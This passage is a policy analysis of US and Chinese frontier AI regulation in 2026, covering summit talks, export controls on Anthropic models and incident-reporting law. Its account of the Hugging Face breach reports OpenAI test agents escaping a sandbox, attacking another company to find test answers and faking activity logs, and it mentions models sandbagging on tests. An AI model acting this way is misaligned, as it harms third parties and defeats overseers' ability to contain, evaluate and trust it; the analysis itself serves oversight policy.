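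That day, Trump also told the assembled leaders he opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law.

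The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the Lima commitment well beyond nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. It also concerns military use of AI, which is outside the scope of the domestic rules on developers.

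It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered trade and Iran. By 20 November there were no clear reports of a separate session between officials. The incident channel had not progressed far either. The White House said in September that the two countries had agreed to establish it, but in November The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore one.

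### Talks and domestic rules

The talks have so far not linked the two countries' domestic rules, and neither government has offered to keep, tighten or drop a rule in return for a similar step by the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. That is close to Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel, in which neither country's measures depend on the other's.

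The incident channel could change this if it needs new domestic law. Triolo points out that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. If the two governments agreed on what counts as serious and wrote that definition into their reporting rules, each country's rule would depend partly on the other's promise. They would then be coordinating explicitly, but only on reporting.

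Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the talks' modest results in September may be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Aalok Mehta of CSIS also had modest hopes before the summit, telling the Los Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

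American officials' arguments support the sceptics. In 2025 Sacks, who thought China was only months behind, warned against overregulation. According to CBS News, Trump said after the September summit that the American lead was a year or more and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If both a small lead and a large one are reasons not to slow down, it is hard to see what state of the race would persuade Washington to slow down.

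McGuire himself allows that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. It could start with Trump's belief that China has no guardrails. In the game described at the beginning, a government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 50 percent needs evidence more than twice as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one. If it puts the chance at only 20 percent, it needs evidence more than eight times as likely. If regular contact raised a US official's estimate from 20 percent to 50, that official would find a later Chinese rule, such as the planned standard for AI agents, much more persuasive.

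Better information can also make a government less willing to show restraint. American officials would learn how little China's filing rules cover frontier risks, and Chinese officials would learn that federal testing in the United States is voluntary. Dialogue makes restraint more likely only when the other country's rules are stricter than a government believes, as when an American president thinks companies in China can do anything.

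## Do the rules slow or stop anything dangerous at the frontier?

No safety law in either country is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run, or to have blocked a frontier model because of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The clearest legal halt came in June 2026, when the Trump administration used American export law to take two Anthropic models offline for about two and a half weeks. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems a month later, California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not apply, and OpenAI decided for itself how far to slow down.

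### Where the law reaches a model

In the table, "halt" means officials can stop a model or withhold permission for it, and "disclose" means the developer must tell the state or the public something but may proceed. The US column describes the duties of large developers under the state laws, unless otherwise noted.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Disclose: a published framework for catastrophic risks | No specific duty until the developer offers a public service |
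| Internal use | Disclose: confidential risk summaries to the state | Exempt from the Interim Measures |
| Testing | Disclose a few kinds of incident; federal tests are voluntary | Disclose cybersecurity incidents within hours |
| Public chatbot | Disclose test results by release day; one federal export order halted access, on disputed authority | Halt: filing before launch |
| Release of weights | Disclose, as for a chatbot | No filing for the weights alone |
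| Copies that others run | No power to recall them | Halt, but only for public services in mainland China |
| Military and intelligence use | Largely outside the state laws | Outside the Interim Measures |

If an American company promises in its framework to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of ability, California's SB 53 would hold it to that promise. But if the company kept training, the state could only seek a fine, because SB 53 gives no official the power to order a stop.

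The rules are weakest before release, when the most capable models exist only inside the companies that develop them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to keep using models internally that are more capable than any on the market, often with fewer safeguards. China's filing requirement comes too late to address this, because a company may have used a model internally for months before it applies to launch a chatbot.

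### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5, a publicly available model, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system on which Fable 5 was built. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners on its own staff. It could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone that night. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

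*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes it hard to see the order as applying a general safety standard.

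Export control is also an odd way to make a model safe, since it leaves Americans free to use the same model. The order became a general shutdown only because Anthropic had difficulty separating American users from others.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for later models, and report malicious activity to the government. The order produced some safety promises, although no published rule had specified what Anthropic needed to fix.

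### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, the department had regularly sent such unpublished "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to control access to an AI model.

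Both provisions fit the case badly. The second applies to particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code, and the department had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

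The government has two plausible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Officials could also argue that access amounts to a transfer because foreign laboratories can use it to distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second argument weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

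An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order may have had its largest effect on other companies. On 26 June another developer announced that it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, at the government's request. The company could in principle have refused, because the president's executive order of 2 June expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,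 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

This is probably the strongest restraint on American releases, but it is a poor basis for coordination with China. The US government has published no standard that Beijing could match, and the June order treated foreign access as the danger. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

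### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

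Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to the Reuters report *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The testing organisation METR later established that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, Mission Local reports.

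Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's was in force. Arnold and Llerena examined whether it required a report of the attack. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage, which nobody alleged. The fourth covers deception of the developer, and they doubted the attack met all its conditions. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Because the harm was financial and limited, with no injuries, it was also hard to argue that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

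The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception was less of an obstacle. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguably did not apply, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. KQED overstates the exception when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month METR published its findings, including that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but the dispute about catastrophic risk remains. A law meant to give officials early warning should not depend on facts that took outside investigators weeks to find.

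KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told law enforcement and other authorities. It is not known whether OpenAI also sent California a report under SB 53, because such reports are confidential. A report with only the required details would have added little, since the law requires hardly more than a date and a short summary. The law also did not cover other incidents that emerged at about the same time. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

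The investigation OpenAI allowed was also limited. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate.

### Pauses that no regulator ordered

OpenAI revealed on 20 July that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 18 August it said it had strengthened containment, widened its monitoring and slowed some training while it checked whether the new safeguards worked, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, and no regulator ordered either company's pause.

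These decisions affected training and testing, the stages the law constrains least. They also came as legal pressure was growing. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in a joint letter (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena. The states' influence is hard to isolate because OpenAI had also lost control of its agents, which was an obvious reason to act. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and a foreign government has no rule from which to predict when it will.

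The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to have recognised that those laws could do little about the pace of development. In September they asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which third parties would verify. They explained that AI's progress was likely to exceed "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

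### Delays in China

The best-documented case of Chinese rules delaying AI products is still from 2023, when companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules mainly concern content, so the delay shows that Beijing can hold back commercial products, but not that it has done so because a model was dangerous.

The closest Chinese example of a restriction for safety reasons came in early 2026, when regulators limited who could use the OpenClaw agent, an existing tool. They did not block a frontier model.

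A delayed Chinese model launch is weak evidence that safety rules slowed it, because Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips. A company may postpone a launch because it cannot finish training or lacks the computing power to serve many users. Outsiders could attribute a delay to safety rules only if they knew that officials had rejected a filing over a dangerous ability, and the CAC does not publish rejections. Officials also have little incentive to cause delays. The Standard reports that Beijing has been pushing companies to use AI in every industry since early 2026.

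The rules apparently did not prevent the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Soon after its launch, British and American testers found a hacking ability that no binding Chinese rule had required anyone to test for.

### After the weights are out

A developer that keeps its weights private can change or withdraw a model at any time. Anthropic was able to disable Fable worldwide within hours because every user depended on its servers. If it had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but would not have affected copies already downloaded.

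The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a stock of chips that inspectors can count. The June order is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the order took effect the same night. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

If a small company in Ohio downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its refusals and sells access to Americans, no frontier rule in either country requires anyone to test the altered model. China's Interim Measures do not apply because the service is not offered to the public in mainland China. The Ohio company is exempt from most of the duties in the American state laws because its revenue is below $500 million. The original developer may have had to publish a framework and test results if it was large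 enough and offered the model in a state with such a law, but those documents describe the model before the Ohio company changed it. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model for an attack.

Regulators can regain some control when a copy returns to a regulated market. Another company that built a public chatbot on the altered model in Shanghai would have to register or file it. That protects Chinese users from the chatbot, but not a hospital abroad that someone attacks with a private copy.

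Open weights also help defenders. According to The Standard, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful. A rule that kept such models from the public would have taken away a tool the victim needed.

The least careful release can undo some of the restraint shown elsewhere. If American companies withhold a dangerous ability and a Chinese company later publishes weights that have it, American restraint has only delayed public access to that ability. The same would be true if the countries were reversed.

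### Military and intelligence use

Neither country's rules for developers do much to limit its armed forces. The American state laws exempt lawful federal activity, and China's army could run a frontier model without filing it with regulators.

In the most visible US conflict over military limits on AI, the government pressured a developer to drop a restriction. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was still fighting the decision in court in June.

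The director of the National Security Agency chooses which models the voluntary early-access scheme covers. The agency protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it will use what it learns for both purposes.

### Does a duty to disclose change what developers do?

Supporters of disclosure laws can point to lawsuits, since the more specific a company's published commitments are, the more easily a prosecutor can compare them with its conduct. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI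 replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

But Bonta brought his claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, under general California law, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests models would matter much more and be the first of its kind. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

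Disclosure duties may also have effects inside a company that the public would seldom notice. Someone has to write the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, and a manager who signs it may ask questions that nobody had asked before. Arnold and Llerena point out, however, that if a company must report the assessments it makes and the law sets no minimum for them, it has a reason to make fewer or less rigorous ones.

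Public pressure has changed at least one company's position. OpenAI opposed California's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But the pressure came from an attack first revealed by its victim rather than by a report under SB 53.

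The opposing case is that these laws mostly codify what leading companies already did. The state's own reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says the same of the major developers' safety frameworks, but also that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. CSIS also found that the bills that became law were mostly those close to industry practice. If they passed because companies could already comply, they are unlikely to change much of what those companies do.

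The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED. A law that makes such promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less, but that may not have been the main reason here, since Anthropic explained its own change by saying that competitors would continue development if it paused.

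Even SB 53's central requirement, that companies follow their own frameworks, has not been clearly tested. In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its framework called for. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI was defending itself by calling its own criteria ambiguous, according to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on the minor website Intelligibberish. No public lawsuit under SB 53 followed. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

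The evidence so far favours the sceptics' view of the largest developers. No launch date, training run or test is known to have changed because of a duty to disclose. The law may have had more effect on companies that had no framework before, but there is little evidence about them.

### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027. If it lists only two or three incidents from all developers, the legal definition excludes most of what the companies consider a loss of control. A much larger number would suggest that officials learn more than the public can see.

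The lawsuit could produce better evidence. Internal messages might show managers delaying a test because their framework required it, or lawyers advising them to make the framework vaguer. Published documents cannot show such motives. Successive versions of the frameworks will also help, because SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify material changes. If companies keep replacing firm conditions for stopping with general statements about weighing risks, the disclosure requirement is documenting weaker commitments but not preventing them.

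Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold would come closer to measuring the law's effect. If developers began testing for biological risks soon after crossing it, while those with similar models and slightly less revenue did not, the law would be the likely cause. But there are so few frontier developers that there might be only two or three cases to compare. In China, one published refusal of a filing because the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would be stronger evidence that the rules stop something dangerous than any number of successful filings.

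## Could the existing regulatory machinery enforce limits on frontier models?

Neither government could reliably stop a frontier training run today, though the United States has better testers and Chinese officials can stop a company faster. In both countries, the people who understand the models best have little power over the companies that build them.

Each government's latent capacity is the legal powers, institutions and skills it built for present rules and could later use to enforce stricter limits. For example, a tax office that already receives every employer's payroll records can start collecting a new payroll tax within months, while one that first has to find the employers may need years.

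### Five things a regulator needs

Suppose a government forbids companies to train any model that can carry out a large cyberattack by itself. To enforce the ban, officials need to know who is training which models, and a way to measure this ability. They need legal power to order a halt and staff who can tell whether the company has obeyed. They also need access to political leaders, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will appeal to those leaders directly.

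The ratings below are rough judgements of how each country stood at the end of November 2026.

| Element | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who is training what | Weak: states can identify the large developers, but nobody has to announce a training run | Weak: the CAC learns of a service when the company files it |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Strong, but mostly with the developer's consent: CAISI, NSA, Energy Department | Partial: CAICT and state-backed laboratories, with no official evaluator in charge |
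| Legal power to order a halt | Weak for training; partial for foreign access, through export controls | Strong for public services; no specific power over training |
| Staff able to judge compliance | Partial: CAISI, New York's new office, Illinois auditors from 2028 | Partial: the CAC and its provincial offices, experienced mainly in content |
| Access to political leaders | Strong for the president's task force, weak for CAISI | Strong for the CAC, weak for the laboratories |

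Both governments are weakest at seeing how companies develop frontier models. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, now wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In China, the state economic planner oversees data centres, so it probably knows where the largest chip clusters are, but not what companies train on them.

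### Experts without authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the planned US-China dialogue, argues that no single institution in either country can test models, weigh national security and industrial policy, conduct diplomacy and reach top leaders. It calls this mismatch between knowledge and power an "expertise-authority gap".

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the clearest American example. It says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). Its parent agency, NIST (2026), says that developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that experts from other agencies advise it through a joint task force. But CAISI cannot stop a release, and it has little political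 protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, though any pause was short or incomplete, since its joint report on Kimi K3 came out in July.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence because its director decides which models the June order covers, but that decision is based only on the models' cyber abilities. The Energy Department also has expertise. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

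The Commerce Department's export control office can act quickly. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the office announced new limits on chip shipments to data centres in five countries, and that they took effect that Thursday. But the office's powers cover exports, not the safety of models.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he set up in October, has the political access that CAISI lacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first formal meeting, it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026). Its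 recommendations are due in February 2027. The Justice Department has a separate task force to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has legal authority and close ties to the country's top leaders. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The Party commission that oversees the CAC includes Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. However, the CAC's staff know far more about prohibited speech than about pathogens or malware.

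Several Chinese organizations outside the CAC test models for dangerous abilities. CAICT, which is part of the industry ministry, found dangerous hacking abilities in Chinese coding models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests for frontier risks. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested its own models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the results. TC260, a standards committee, can turn such tests into standards but cannot punish anyone for failing them. The foreign ministry, which would probably handle much of the diplomacy, cannot give orders to the CAC, the economic planner or the army.

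Diplomats and White House staff ran the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, without technical agencies. Asia Society blames this kind of gap for the talks' failure. That may be part of the reason, but the Trump administration also rejected much of Biden's AI policy and might have dropped the talks even if engineers had run them. Asia Society itself says that mistrust and competition remain fundamental.

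### Reporting an incident within a day

Suppose the two governments agree to notify each other of a serious AI incident within 24 hours after the developer discovers it. At nine on a Monday morning, engineers in San Francisco find that one of their AI agents has broken into a hospital network in Chengdu and copied patient records. Nobody is hurt, and the hospital has not noticed.

The company must first tell its own government, but American law probably does not require it to do so in time. The company might not have to report the break-in at all unless there was an injury or clear deception. Even the shortest state deadline, which applies when lives are in immediate danger, would let the company wait 24 hours before telling any official. The state would then have to inform Washington.

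Federal officials want AI developers to report incidents faster, but no federal statute specific to AI requires it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a reporting system and that Clayton has said the task force is considering making reports mandatory. A House bill introduced in June would require reports of dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*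 (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

If the company reports the break-in by noon, someone in Washington has until nine the next morning to decide whether to tell Beijing. Washington has not publicly assigned that decision to any official. Whoever makes it has to find out what the agent copied, whether it is still inside and whether anyone ordered the attack. The NSA may object to sharing details if the agent used a software flaw that Beijing does not know about.

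The message then has to reach a Chinese official who can judge it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A quick warning would help, especially if it included the agent's activity logs, but the logs might reveal how the model works.

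Suppose a Hangzhou company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Ohio. If China's cybersecurity reporting rules apply, the company has four hours to tell the provincial CAC, and in serious cases the provincial CAC has one more hour to tell the national office. Beijing would then have 19 hours left. But lawyers could dispute whether damage to a foreign network counts, and the security ministries might want to delay the message.

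Both cases support Paul Triolo's point that domestic reporting has to come first. Without it, each government can pass on only what companies volunteer or what it finds out for itself. According to VOA, he also expects the channel to need its own technical staff and says it will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks the two leaders should be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

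A 24-hour deadline would be demanding. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. The two governments could make it easier to meet the deadline by asking for a short notice first and the analysis later. In the Chengdu case, Washington would need a federal deadline of a few hours, a definition of "serious" that covers a break-in without injuries, and a named official with authority to send the message.

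### Halting training above a threshold

A halt to training is much harder to enforce. Suppose both governments agree that a developer must stop training once its model can complete a certain simulated network attack unaided in at least half of its attempts.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a test | CAISI could design one; the NSA's own threshold is classified | CAICT or a state laboratory could design one, and TC260 could publish it |
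| Find the training runs | New reporting law | Extend filing to models in training |
| Order the halt | Act of Congress | New State Council regulation or amended Interim Measures |
| Check that training has stopped | Inspectors or evaluators inside companies | CAC inspectors, with help from state laboratories |

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the developer would have to test copies saved during training. British and American testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, which is too few for a reliable result. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would score below five out of ten about one time in six. With 100 attempts, it would score below 50 less than one time in fifty. More attempts don't help if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

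The two governments would also have to share the test. The Next Web reports that the US cyber benchmarks and threshold for covered models are classified, and that officials share the threshold only with developers "as appropriate". The administration has also not published the rest of its voluntary framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A shared limit would need a separate test that both countries could see.

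The US president's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, offers little help in enforcing limits on frontier models because it includes a disclaimer that it authorises no mandatory licence. He could withdraw the disclaimer, but that would not give him a power Congress had not granted. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a developer ordered to stop training would cite that case.

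Export controls might slow a training run by keeping foreign employees away from the model, as the June letter to Anthropic did, but they would not stop American engineers from continuing it. American emergency economic powers are mainly for threats from abroad, so they are poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model at home.

Congress would therefore have to act. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but they could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill covers deployment, so it would not stop a training run.

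Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November come closer to enforcing limits on frontier models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would let the government block a model's training or use if its abilities pass set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Evaluators would have the same access as employees, which would help show whether training had stopped. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

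Other bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam, in *United States*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and many more to override a veto.

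China could act faster. The CAC and the other bodies that issued the Interim Measures could remove the exemption for research, or the State Council could issue a new regulation, which could borrow some language from the TC260 Framework. According to TC260, Version 3.0 of the Framework calls for prompt action against risks to human survival and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

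Beijing might act without a new rule. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Officials could probably stop a training run just as suddenly. But an American observer could not easily tell whether a private instruction to developers covered all of them, or when it stopped applying. Chinese companies also don't always cooperate. Asia Society reports that they have resisted official attempts to list the data they hold.

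A company could evade a limit by moving a training run to another data centre or describing it as a different project, so inspectors would need to see both the computing records and the models. The present rules hardly cover the armed forces, which would need separate orders. In the meantime, developers could stop voluntarily. Anthropic has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect its weights. This shows that a pause is feasible, but Anthropic chose the length and conditions itself.

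### Rules that depend on the rival

Each government could instead pass a limit that takes effect only when the other adopts a comparable one. This lets a legislature commit without the risk that its country will hold back alone. The 1992 US law on nuclear testing used the reverse condition, ending the US ban if another country tested.

In the game described at the beginning, a limit that one side adopts by itself is worthwhile only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. A conditional limit needs much less confidence. Let *p* be the chance that the rival passes a genuine conditional limit of its own, and *s* the chance that it passes a sham one, fools the first government and races. In every other case, both race. The conditional limit is then worth

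4*p* + 0*s* + 2(1 − *p* − *s*) = 2 + 2*p* − 2*s*.

Refusing to pass any limit has a payoff of 2, because a rival with a genuine conditional rule will not hold back alone. The conditional limit is therefore better whenever a genuine response (probability *p*) is more likely than a successful sham (probability *s*).

Conditional limits need careful wording, because if each country's law waits until the other's limit is in force, neither will ever take effect. American states avoided this problem in their agreement to choose the president by national popular vote. Each member's law takes effect once states with a majority in the Electoral College have passed the agreement, so no state has to wait for another to start applying it. China and the United States could likewise each accept the other's conditional law as meeting its own condition and set a common starting date.

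Conditional rules have worked when the other side had something to gain. A 1984 US law protected foreign companies' chip designs mainly if their governments gave American designs similar protection. Japan passed its own law the following year. An AI limit offers no such commercial reward, so Beijing would reciprocate only if it valued American restraint for its own sake.

Deciding what counts as comparable is also hard. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30 percent by 2020 instead of 20 if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU never found that they had, and kept the lower target. The United States and the EU have also had trouble comparing their privacy rules. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the European Commission's approval of American data protection.

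AI limits would be harder to compare across the two systems than privacy rules. Suppose Congress banned training models that score above a certain level on a test, and the CAC privately told ten companies to stop at the same level. China's limit might work just as well, but a US official who could see only published law would have to reject it. If the official accepted any published text, a guidance document might be enough to trigger the American limit.

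A president who opposed limits could refuse to certify any Chinese rule, while one who wanted to protect a diplomatic agreement could ignore signs of cheating. Congress could reduce both risks by listing in advance the evidence needed for certification, such as results on a shared test and a public record of enforcement, and by requiring a new decision every year.

### Content control, consent and emergency powers

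China's filing system may not adapt well to frontier risks. A CAC official can read a chatbot's answer and tell whether it insults a national hero, but may need a biologist to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Zhang and colleagues argue that officials could extend the present rules, since the rules already require assessments, monitoring and measurable pass marks. That seems right for testing a chatbot before launch, where the CAC could add questions about weapons and hire outside experts to mark the answers. The argument is much less convincing for training runs, which the CAC does not routinely see.

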